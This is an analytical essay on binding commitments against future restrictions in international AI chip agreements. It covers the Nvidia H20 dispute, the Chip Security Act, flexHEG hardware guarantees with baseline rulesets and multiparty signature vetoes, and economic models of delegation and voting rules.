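# Binding commitments not to add restrictions in AI agreements

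## Why a party may want a guarantee against future restrictions

Under an agreement on artificial intelligence, a state or a company may have to accept controls on its computing hardware, such as a mechanism that reports a chip's location, or a cap on the size of the models it trains. A guarantee against future restrictions is an accompanying promise that harsher controls will not follow, or will follow only under conditions the parties agree on beforehand. The promise can rest on a treaty, domestic law or the design of the chip. Such guarantees for AI are still mostly proposals, but a 2025 dispute over one Nvidia chip made the worry behind them public.

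### The H20 dispute

The American company Nvidia designed its H20 AI chip to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. The Trump administration still blocked its sale there in April 2025, then lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025) that the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also referred to US lawmakers who wanted tracking on the advanced chips that American firms sell abroad.

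Those lawmakers' bill was the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced in May 2025. It would require high-end chips to carry "security mechanisms" for detecting smuggling or exploitation. The regulator's complaint also covered remote shutdown, for which it cited only the unnamed experts.

Nvidia denied that anyone could access or control its chips remotely, and its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that its processors do not have kill switches and should not have them. The post's first objection is that a built-in shutoff is a single point of failure that hostile actors can find and use. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with a built-in means of government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The second objection compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping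 a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer later decides that the customer shouldn't be driving. The customer has a problem even if only the dealer can use the remote, because the dealer can still decide to stop the car. Better engineering can address the security risk, at least in principle, but it doesn't remove the seller's power to intervene later.

### How controls grew after 2025

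The post described optional software under the user's control favorably, and Nvidia soon offered some. Its fleet-monitoring software lets data-center operators track the power use, errors and physical location of their GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The software was opt-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, and could not disable a chip remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

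On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider compliance program, and the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, became mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia said it wanted to combat smuggling and diversion, as quoted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is a reasonable aim, and location records are much less restrictive than a kill switch. Still, a cloud company that read and understood the terms in 2025 would have been wrong to expect the same terms a year later.

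The Chip Security Act moved in the same direction, more slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, quotes the committee's text. Under that text, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also count. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and would have up to a year after enactment to require one on exported chips. A foreign buyer could not tell from this text whether to expect on-site audits or a chip that reports its own location.

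The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes Foster's 12 November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately that they could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The most demanding option under discussion would have each GPU send a signal, or ping, that others could use to locate it.

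In July 2026 lawmakers moved to fold the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defense bill, a step Beijing denounced, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The House released the final version of its defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), it includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that businesses would face new requirements to track their chips and that the House was expected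 to vote as early as that week. As of 9 December Congress had not passed the bill, and its wording may differ from the committee text of March.

### What comes with an updateable control

A party that accepts an updateable control also accepts whatever its controller may add later. Suppose a buyer agrees to firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) that reports a chip's location. The controller can later use the same update channel to stop the chip from running outside certain countries, training a model above a certain size, or operating after a license lapses. The buyer can study the current rule and decide that it is tolerable, but can't study rules that don't exist yet, so a cautious buyer will assume that some of them will be bad.

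The lack of a guarantee also hurts the controlling side. If a rival would accept location checks but cannot get a device limited to them, it may refuse the device or build its own chips, and then nothing is verified. A believable limit on later restrictions could therefore be worth as much to the controlling side as to the rival.

### How a flexHEG device would work

The most developed design for an updateable control on AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research funder. They want the device to stand in for a trusted third party between states that have none.

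The outermost part is a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and an added processor. If someone tries to open it, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign claims about itself. A stricter setting would also blow microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the added processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which partly addresses the H20 worry.

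The added processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. Guarantee processors in many devices can pool what they observe to certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than some total number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact figure. The processor can also optionally enforce a ruleset, which is whatever rules its firmware currently contains. A ruleset might block very large training runs that lack particular safety features.

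Because the ruleset is in firmware, it can be replaced, so the design must specify who can replace it. The usual method in computing is a digital signature. The party in charge of updates holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each new version. The device stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. It uses this key to check new firmware and rejects the file if anything in it differs from what the key holder signed. Whoever holds the private key therefore controls the ruleset. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should have that control, and mention options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. A device could require several signatures before it accepts a change.

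A signature proves where firmware came from but does not show that its contents are harmless. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and auditable, so an owner could presumably read a new rule before it took effect, but that alone would not let the owner decline it.

If updates are voluntary, an owner who dislikes the new version can stay on the old one but goes without the new security fixes. Petrie and colleagues also describe forced updates, which the device must install at regular intervals (every three months in their example), or the guarantee processor blocks the chip from operating. An owner then cannot avoid a new restriction by ignoring the update. The interval is programmable, so the controllers could shorten it. They can also stop every device without a kill switch by signing no updates and letting the interval run out, unless the devices can fall back on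 a baseline ruleset, a simple permanent set of permissions.

The paper reasonably counts the flexibility to change rules as a strength. AI changes fast, nobody knows which risks will turn out to be real, and a rule fixed in 2025 might be useless or harmful a few years later. But a wary buyer fears this flexibility because it also allows new restrictions to be added quickly.

Nobody sells such a device yet, and FlexHEGs exist only as designs and early prototypes. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant is feasible, but they listed unsolved technical problems and thought that early versions might have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. Some related technology is already on the market. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while a processor works on it, runs on Nvidia's GPUs, though in April 2025 it did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs. Fleet Intelligence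 reports location. Neither comes in an enclosure that could withstand a hostile state or lets several governments jointly control a ruleset.

In the path that Petrie and colleagues sketch, the early push comes from US export controls and demand for better protection of AI models, and international governance comes later. That order could matter because Chinese buyers would first encounter the technology as a tool of American export policy, which is roughly how their regulator already saw the H20.

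### Two ways to make the promise credible

A government can easily promise to leave a ruleset alone, but getting a rival to believe it is harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) draws on international relations research to classify ways of making promises credible. It considers a much larger promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, even if it could easily do so. Patell and Guest fear that a rival who doubted this promise might start a preventive war. The methods in the paper are more applicable to chips than the stakes it describes.

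One method is to add a penalty for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest call this tying hands and class it among costly signals, along with acts such as mobilizing troops in a crisis. A government that ties its hands loses nothing if it keeps its word. The standard example is a public pledge that voters and other states would punish the government for abandoning. For chips, the equivalent might be a treaty clause that lets the other side retaliate against any new restriction.

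The other method is to take an action that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". One example would be a chip that rejects any firmware that would cut its permissions below a fixed minimum, no matter who signs the firmware.

A tied-hands promise can fail when conditions change, because it holds only while the government sees the cost of breaking it as greater than the gain. Patell and Guest set a stricter condition, that the cost must exceed the gain even a highly aggressive government would see. Otherwise, such a government could feign restraint, wait and then break the promise.

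They name two reasons why powerful AI makes this hard. The power shift problem is that the promise has to hold in a future where the promising state is far stronger. By then *g* may be enormous and *c* may have shrunk, because sums that look large today could be trivial after rapid growth, and a dominant state has less to fear from other states' disapproval. The type shift problem is that a state's "type", here its appetite for exploiting an advantage, can change. Formal models of signaling usually treat it as fixed, but officials leave office and those who stay can change their minds. A rival may trust the present government completely and still doubt the one that will be in power in ten years.

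American chip policy under a single president offers a mild example of type shift. The administration blocked the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. That same year, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove an export measure called the Gain AI Act from the defense bill. The Business Times reports that a year later the House version of the bill contained three such measures.

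The power shift problem is probably less severe for chips than for national survival. One more restriction on a rival's data centers is usually worth much less than the ability to dominate that rival, so a modest penalty might deter a party from adding one. Patell and Guest also note that a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for instance until it catches up. But the gain from cutting off a competitor's computing rises with the importance of that computing, so the promise would be weakest when the other side most depended on it.

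Foreclosure makes it unnecessary to compare *c* and *g*, because the option is gone. But a chip can foreclose only restrictions imposed through the chip itself. A state that can never tighten the firmware can still refuse to sell the next shipment, and the US government did not need access to anyone's firmware to block the H20. Foreclosure also removes useful options along with abusive ones. If a training method turned out to be dangerous, the parties might have given up the means to stop it.

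How much to foreclose is where the proposals part ways, and there are five main positions:

1. Some permissions should be permanent, so that no later rule can stop a chip from doing a basic range of work.
2. Every major party should be able to block a new restriction by withholding its signature.
3. Restrictions should expire on a set date unless the parties agree to renew them.
4. The hardware should verify what chips do and have no power to impose rules on them.
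5. The parties should keep the power to tighten the rules, because nobody can say in advance which restrictions AI will make necessary.

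## The case for permissions that no later rule can remove

A permanent floor is a set of uses that a chip will allow whatever rules come later. If the floor in an agreement signed this year lets owners run small groups of chips as they like, they can still do so in fifteen years, even if every government that signed has changed its mind. A veto protects the states that hold one and a renewal vote protects whoever can win it, but a floor also protects owners and small states that have no say in the rules.

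### From the original vision to a "bill of rights"

The flexHEG concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes chips that check their own compliance with rules set by several states, so that nobody needs a central chip registry, geolocation or human inspectors. Another of its aims, "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers", conflicts with this, because decision-makers could bring back the registry and the geolocation in the next update. The memo lists provable geolocation as an optional input.

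Dalrymple proposed writing limits on future rulesets into the ruleset itself, according to Petrie and colleagues (2025). No update could then require a device to report to the authorities, and they would not need to know who owned a device or where it was.

In the same month as the memo, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler idea in their interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They worried that forced updates could ratchet the rules tighter until they became arbitrarily intrusive, so they suggested that every chip be able to revert to one permanently approved firmware version. The version they give as an example limits how many chips can work together and restricts nothing else.

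By 2025 this version had become the baseline ruleset. Petrie and colleagues compared it to a bill of rights because it would guarantee that some forms of computation are always allowed. It may be even more permanent than a bill of rights, since a legislature can repeal a statute or amend a constitution, but the baseline ruleset would sit in a part of the chip that no signature can change.

### What a floor changes

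The baseline is normally stricter than the current ruleset, so most owners would never want to use it, but it still limits what later rule-makers can do. Suppose the baseline lets an owner run a hundred chips together on any task. If a new ruleset allowed less than that, owners could revert to the baseline and ignore the new ruleset. Rule-makers who want owners to stay on the current firmware therefore have to offer them something better than the baseline.

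A floor also makes a breakdown in negotiations less dangerous. Without one, a state that can block updates could demand concessions by threatening to let every device's firmware expire. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a worse case, in which the blocking state has found a way around the controls on its own chips and gains by disabling everyone else's. With a baseline ruleset, the other states' chips would drop to a reduced level of service instead of stopping. If that level covered most uses other than research and development, Aarne and Petrie think the agreement might not need a separate procedure for extending expired firmware.

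The floor could also make majority voting easier to accept. Under a k-of-n rule, an update takes effect once at least *k* of *n* votes or signatures support it, so some states will lose votes, but those states could revert to the baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. This is a serious limitation, since an AI agreement would probably matter most to states with frontier programs. Being allowed to keep its hospitals' diagnostic models running would not reassure such a state about falling behind.

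An agreement could also weaken a floor without changing it. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues considered replacing forced updates with an incentive, under which up-to-date devices would not work with outdated ones and might not send them frontier models. If the agreement treated devices on the baseline the same way, their owners could still compute whatever the floor permitted, but without the best models or access to up-to-date devices. A party that wants the floor to have practical value would have to negotiate over these restrictions as well.

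### How a chip keeps the floor

A baseline ruleset must be exempt from some protections that are otherwise good practice. Secure devices often reject old firmware, because an attacker could reinstall a version with known flaws. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this protection. To force updates, it adds a periodic license that names the oldest version still allowed. If the license does not arrive, or the installed version is too old, the guarantee processor can stop the chip. The guarantee processor must load the baseline however old it is, and even if no one has issued a license.

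That exemption should not be in ordinary firmware, where a large enough group of signers could delete it with an update. In this design, an update can also change how the device accepts later updates, including whose signatures count and how many it needs. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a specific commitment about future updates requires unmodifiable structure in the guarantee logic, which also means that nobody can patch a flaw in that structure without the owner's cooperation.

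They also warn that it is hard to decide how much the floor should permit. If it permits too much, the agreement can no longer govern the computing that worries people, and if it permits too little, owners are hardly better off than with no floor. Of the two kinds of permission in the flexHEG reports, one handles this problem by limiting the size of a job and the other by approving its content.

### Small clusters: the cluster-size rule

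The cluster-size rule allows any computation, provided that only a small amount of hardware takes part. It relies on the fact that training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips exchanging data at high speed. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues adapted it from a RAND Corporation proposal called Fixed Set. It works in four steps:

1. By default, a chip exchanges data with other chips only at very low bandwidth. It can do useful work alone but is a poor choice for any job too large for one chip.
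2. An owner who wants to run a larger job names a set of chips that should form a cluster.
3. The guarantee processors on those chips confirm with one another that they have the same list of members. They also check that the members' combined capacity, in arithmetic operations per second, is below a cap.
4. Data then moves quickly inside the cluster, while traffic to and from the outside stays at very low bandwidth.

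Encryption can enforce the membership list. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed procedure for forming clusters, each guarantee processor generates a random session key and uses it to encrypt everything its chip sends. It then encrypts the session key with the public key of each chip on the list and sends out the encrypted copies. A chip that is not on the list can intercept the traffic but cannot read it.

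To do this, the guarantee processor first needs the other chips' public keys. Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to get them. The processor can request them from an external governance system, which returns the keys with a certificate approving the connection, or it can look them up in a local table. Only the local table suits a permanent floor, because a system that approves clusters can also withhold approval, and the owner would again depend on someone's permission. The manufacturer would typically supply the table. For international use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can check the tables for consistency.

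The cap on each cluster's computing capacity achieves little unless the bandwidth limit keeps clusters from working together. Suppose that a dangerous training run takes 10²⁶ operations and that the cap is 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about fifty of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 8-bit speed Petrie and Aarne give. One cluster at full speed would need a billion seconds, or 32 years, but a hundred clusters that could work together perfectly would need less than four months.

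A strict bandwidth limit would make even harmless work tedious, because an owner has to load data at the start of a job and collect the results at the end. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging the limit over several days, which would allow short bursts but not the sustained exchange that joint training requires. They would also exempt data that only the cluster that sent it can decrypt, so that an owner can make fast backups without passing the contents to another cluster.

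AI systems whose parts need little communication with each other could get around the rule. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, which they describe as several neural networks, each trained to handle some of the inputs. An owner could train each network on its own small cluster and combine them afterwards, and no guarantee processor could easily detect the larger system. Petrie and colleagues reply that smaller experts perform worse, so a size limit still has some effect if its drafters allow for this trick. That is plausible, but a permanent cap would have to allow for it from the start, along with any other tricks people think of later.

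Petrie and colleagues offer two ways to choose the cap. In one, drafters could start from the amount of computing at which a model becomes dangerous, and set the cap low enough that even many unrestricted clusters together could not feasibly reach that amount. This requires assumptions about how much slow links between clusters would delay a training run. It also requires a generous margin, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability.

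The alternative is to base the floor on the computing that people can get anyway. If enough ordinary chips are already in circulation that anyone can build a cluster of a certain size, there is little point in stopping flexHEG owners from building one of the same size. This is the best argument for a floor, because the controlling side would give up only restrictions that a determined violator could evade, while law-abiding owners would gain a permission they can count on.

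The problem is that the amount of uncontrolled computing changes. Aarne and Petrie write that the size of these clusters could be adjusted to match what malicious actors can unavoidably obtain. But a cap that rule-makers can lower is not a permanent floor, so a guarantee would have to allow only increases. If old chips then wore out and the uncontrolled stock shrank, the floor would permit more computing than violators could find elsewhere, which would be a real concession by the controlling side.

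### Large jobs: irrevocably allowed workloads

A small cluster is not much use to a company that serves a popular model to millions of people. For such cases, the flexHEG reports propose irrevocably approving particular workloads at any scale. An authority examines a workload, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards, and cryptographically signs it as safe. The baseline ruleset then allows that workload even on clusters too large to be permitted to run arbitrary workloads. Petrie and colleagues mention commonly run simulations as another candidate.

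They also describe an arrangement in which the baseline would be for everyday use rather than emergencies. Authorities would sign most popular models and other common workloads, so chips that only run finished models could operate on the baseline all the time, without needing a license that someone could withhold. Owners would apply for a license only for general-purpose computing, such as developing new models. This would largely remove the threat of a remote shutdown for most of the economy.

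Whether permanent permissions work depends on who may sign them. Petrie and colleagues warn that letting each state approve workloads for itself could undermine the international ruleset, since a government could declare its own frontier project safe. Requiring every major state to sign would prevent that, but any one of them could then keep a rival's model off the list. The permissions might end up covering little more than old models and weather simulations. Petrie and colleagues say only that the parties should decide the question very deliberately.

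Even with a demanding signature rule, approvals already given would have some value to a wary party. Patell and Guest describe a type shift problem, in which a trustworthy government may be replaced by a hostile one. The hostile government could refuse to sign new approvals, but it could not withdraw those its predecessor had signed.

The same permanence is a problem if a model turns out to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues concede that a model's full potential for misuse may not become known until long after its release. Similarly, if someone finds a way around the safeguards, the approved combination of model and safeguards stays approved. The parties could still prosecute misuse, persuade owners to stop, or leave the approval out of new chips, but they could not stop chips already sold from running the model.

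Signers could reduce this risk by approving only models whose weights anyone can already download, since people could run those on other hardware whatever the chips allowed. This would apply the logic of the cluster-size rule to content, and again protect the uses that matter least to a state with a frontier program. A more generous policy would reassure such a state more but do more damage if the signers made a mistake.

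### Rules about future rules

Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious than a baseline ruleset, which keeps one acceptable option available but leaves rule-makers free to write whatever they like for everyone else. The idea was a rule about future rules that would make certain kinds of rule impossible. The standard example is a ban on "phoning home", under which no update could make a device report to an authority.

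According to Petrie and colleagues, permissions that no later rule can remove would require a formal language for writing every rule, precise definitions in that language of terms such as "phoning home" and "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that no update can alter. This layer would check each update against the definitions and reject any forbidden rule, even if every state had signed it.

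The definitions are hard to write because a rule can have a forbidden effect without mentioning it. One example is a location rule discussed by Petrie and colleagues, in which a chip measures how quickly a trusted landmark server answers its signal and restricts itself if the server is too far away. The chip can send the signal anonymously, and the rule doesn't require it to report anything. But the authority that runs the server can decide to answer only chips that identify themselves, and every owner would then have to reveal which chips they are running. To catch this, the bottom layer would have to account for how people outside the chip will behave.

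Rice's theorem in computer science also sets a limit here, because it shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given nontrivial behavior. Petrie and Aarne raise the theorem in connection with AI workloads and are unsure how much it matters there. It applies equally to updates that contain arbitrary code. Drafters can avoid the problem by restricting updates to a much simpler language, but such a language can express fewer rules, and the purpose of an updateable device was to allow new ones. Some goals may be impossible to express in any such language. Aarne and Petrie mention the principle that rules should not advantage or disadvantage particular states, which a rival would probably care about most.

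For these reasons, Petrie and colleagues judged in 2025 that restrictions on future updates are "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. They added that other parts of the original vision had also failed. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them, so owners would have to share some information with authorities. Nobody could justify fully trusting a new device's tamper protection until it had been widely used, so early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of the devices' owners and locations. Even a perfect ban on phoning home would therefore not have provided the privacy that the memo promised.

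Petrie and colleagues also doubted that people with the power to set rules would agree to limit that power. This objection seems weaker than the technical ones, since a rival may refuse controls that have no limit.

A rule that future rules can only become more permissive needs no formal language. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, and it works in the opposite direction from the ratchet in the interim report. The simplest way to build one is to leave out forced updates. Owners will then install a new ruleset only if they prefer it to the old one, and nobody has to define a forbidden rule in advance. The drawback is that the parties cannot add a restriction when they discover a new risk, or make owners install a security patch.

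Aarne and Petrie can imagine circumstances in which permanent permissions would be acceptable. Suppose a major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them very unsure how dangerous. They might ship new chips that block every workload above a moderate size, then add exceptions as they learn what is safe. The first chips might go only to data centers that run approved models, while existing hardware stayed unrestricted. A state that accepted such a chip would know that its initial terms were the worst it could ever face. Those terms would be very harsh, so this arrangement seems realistic only after a serious scare.

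A baseline ruleset is easier to engineer than a ban on certain kinds of rule, because the chip only has to keep one old version of the rules available and does not have to interpret updates. Aarne and Petrie still consider it very challenging for early devices and suggest that it could perhaps come later. The first buyers would then have no baseline, and their chips would have the shortest record of trustworthy behavior.

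### A formal argument for a limit

An economic model of this choice goes back to Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal has to leave a decision to an agent who will know more when making it but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot write a contract for every circumstance, but can limit the agent's options. In an AI agreement, the principal would be the parties at the time of signing, and the agent would be whoever makes the rules later.

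The simplest version of the model can illustrate the case for a floor, though its numbers are not estimates for any real agreement. Let the right level of restriction be *t*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The parties do not know *t* when they sign. The rule-maker learns *t* later but prefers a level that is higher by a fixed amount *b*. The parties' loss is the squared distance between the level they get and *t*.

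With no limit, the rule-maker always chooses *t* + *b*, and the loss is always *b*². Suppose the parties set a cap *c* on restriction, which is equivalent to a floor under permissions. The rule-maker still chooses *t* + *b* when that is below the cap and otherwise chooses *c*, so the cap binds whenever *t* is above *c* − *b*.

With squared losses, the best cap equals the average right level over the cases where it binds. Those cases run from *c* − *b* up to 1, so their average is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*, which holds for any *b* below 1/2. The expected loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

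If *b* = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. In the 60 percent of cases where *t* is below 0.6, the cap has no effect and the loss is 0.04. In the other 40 percent, the level is 0.8, the right level is between 0.6 and 1, and the average loss is about 0.013. The expected loss is therefore about 0.029, compared with 0.040 without a cap. If the parties distrusted the rule-maker enough to fix the level at 0.5 forever, the expected loss would be about 0.083.

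| Rule-maker's bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with level fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In this model, a cap improves on unlimited discretion if the rule-maker has any bias toward restriction, and the improvement grows with the bias. Once *b* reaches 0.5, the cap always binds, and the parties might as well fix the level of restriction in advance. The table also suggests why negotiators would argue about how low to set the cap. A government that considers itself fair will estimate its own bias near zero and see little need for a cap, while a rival that estimates that government's bias at 0.4 will ask for a low cap.

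Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted decisions under more general conditions. They found that a simple range is optimal when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's, so the result does not depend on the uniform distribution used here. If the bias varies a lot with circumstances, the best set can have gaps, in which case a single cap is not optimal.

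Several assumptions favor the cap or make it look simpler than it would be. The parties know the size of the bias, they cannot influence the rule-maker with payments, and the cap never fails. Without a cap, the rule-maker can set restrictions above 1, the highest level that could ever be right. If the scale stopped at 1, the loss without a cap would be 0.035 instead of 0.040. Restriction has only one dimension, whereas a real ruleset could be lax about training and harsh about location. Finally, a rule that is too lenient produces the same loss as one that is too strict by the same amount, an assumption that people who fear an AI catastrophe would reject.

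The most doubtful assumption is that the parties know the range of possible risks in advance. Suppose they choose the cap of 0.8 because they expect the right level to lie between 0 and 1, but it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.5. With *b* still at 0.2, the expected loss under the cap is about 0.094, more than twice the 0.040 without it. Overestimating the range does much less harm. If the true range ends at 0.5, the rule-maker never wants a level above 0.7, so the cap never binds and the result is the same as without it. Parties who are unsure how bad the risks could get therefore have a reason to set the cap high and so guarantee only a few permissions.

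## The case for letting every major party block a new restriction

A mutual veto would also protect the uses that a permanent floor leaves out, including frontier AI research. Every ruleset update would need the signature of each approver (a state or bloc of states), so any approver could keep the current rules by refusing to sign. Approvers wouldn't have to predict which restrictions they will dislike, because they could read each one when it is proposed.

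### How a chip counts signatures

In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe, the approvers are a few major states or blocs. The guarantee processor receives their public keys during assembly and rejects any firmware that lacks a valid signature from every one of them. The aim is for rules to change only when there is real international agreement about a risk.

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check. Its inputs are the new firmware, a set of signatures labeled by signer, a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the required number of signatures, *k*. It works as follows:

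1. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. It takes a signature and skips it if the signer is not on the list or if it has already counted that signer. Otherwise, one party could submit its own signature *k* times.
3. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash, and counts the signer if they match.
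4. It repeats this with the other signatures and accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the firmware.

Each signer has a veto if *k* equals the number of signers, while a lower *k* makes the check a vote that can pass without every signer's approval. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a similar check for its own governance rules, requiring signatures from *M* of *N* authorized people.

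A veto over rule changes differs from a veto over use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that need regular authorization to keep running, and suggests that several independent entities might have to agree to each authorization. Refusing to sign a rule change leaves the chip as it was, but refusing to authorize use stops it. A party worried about new restrictions therefore wants a veto over rule changes, and should worry about rivals who can refuse authorization.

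The signature check is ordinary cryptography, but the institutions around it do not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs. The review counts flexHEG licenses that several governments must approve as a form of this control.

### How many votes amount to a veto

The main alternative to approvers is a k-of-n rule, under which an update passes if it gets at least *k* of the *n* votes. Some states may hold more votes than others. A party with *v* votes can block an update alone only if the remaining *n* − *v* votes are fewer than *k*, which means *v* > *n* − *k*.

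If there are ten votes (*n*) and a restriction needs seven to pass (*k*), a party with three votes can be outvoted by the other seven, so it needs four for a veto. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs "at least *n-k*" votes, which is one too few. The error doesn't affect their argument, but a state that relied on their formula could end up without a veto.

The condition also limits how many parties can each have a veto. At a threshold of seven, blocking an update takes four votes, so only two parties can have a veto. At eight it takes three votes, so three parties can, and at nine it takes two, so five can. At ten, any party with a vote can block an update.

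### Why major states would bargain for a veto

Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to ensure that rules are neutral between states. If a large enough majority had a political quarrel with one state, or wanted to force it to share its technology, the majority could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly that state uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to negotiate for enough votes to block updates on its own, which would make those states approvers in practice.

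They also argue that letting a supermajority overrule any single state could counter a dangerous concentration of power. States might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be overruled, but the United States and China could each guess that they would be a target of rules on large clusters. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites data from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts with an executive council of only these two countries and gives each a veto.

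Smaller states would have little reason to cooperate with a system they could not influence. Gomes argues that if they lose access to AI without getting a supervised alternative, their AI use will move to smuggled chips and offshore providers, so excluding them harms the major states too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver.

The bloc would then need its own rule for deciding when to sign. If it required unanimity, each member could block a new restriction for everyone, which the major states would probably not accept. If it used majority voting, the bloc could approve a restriction that some of its members opposed. A shared veto therefore protects smaller states against rules that most of them dislike, but does little for a state that objects alone.

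### What a veto costs

The standard account of this trade-off is *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Buchanan and Tullock consider a person choosing a voting rule for a group. They use "external costs" to mean the harm this person expects from other people's decisions. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because anyone can block a decision that would harm them.

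Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity. Under a looser rule, if one member demands too much, the group can seek someone else's vote. Under unanimity it needs everyone, so each member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

If only a few parties must approve a restriction, the bargaining might be tolerable. But Buchanan and Tullock also count the loss from agreements that are never reached, and here those could include a rule that would have prevented a disaster. How harmful a veto seems therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks such a disaster is.

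Aarne and Petrie warn that the most risk-tolerant approver will largely determine how much risk the system accepts, and that the larger the group, the more tolerant this approver will generally be. Suppose, for example, that the strength of evidence for a danger runs from 0 to 1, and that each party signs a restriction once the evidence passes its own threshold. If the thresholds are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, a rule requiring *k* of *n* parties to sign passes the restriction, on average, when the evidence reaches *k*/(*n* + 1).

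| Rule | Average evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.91 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.64 |

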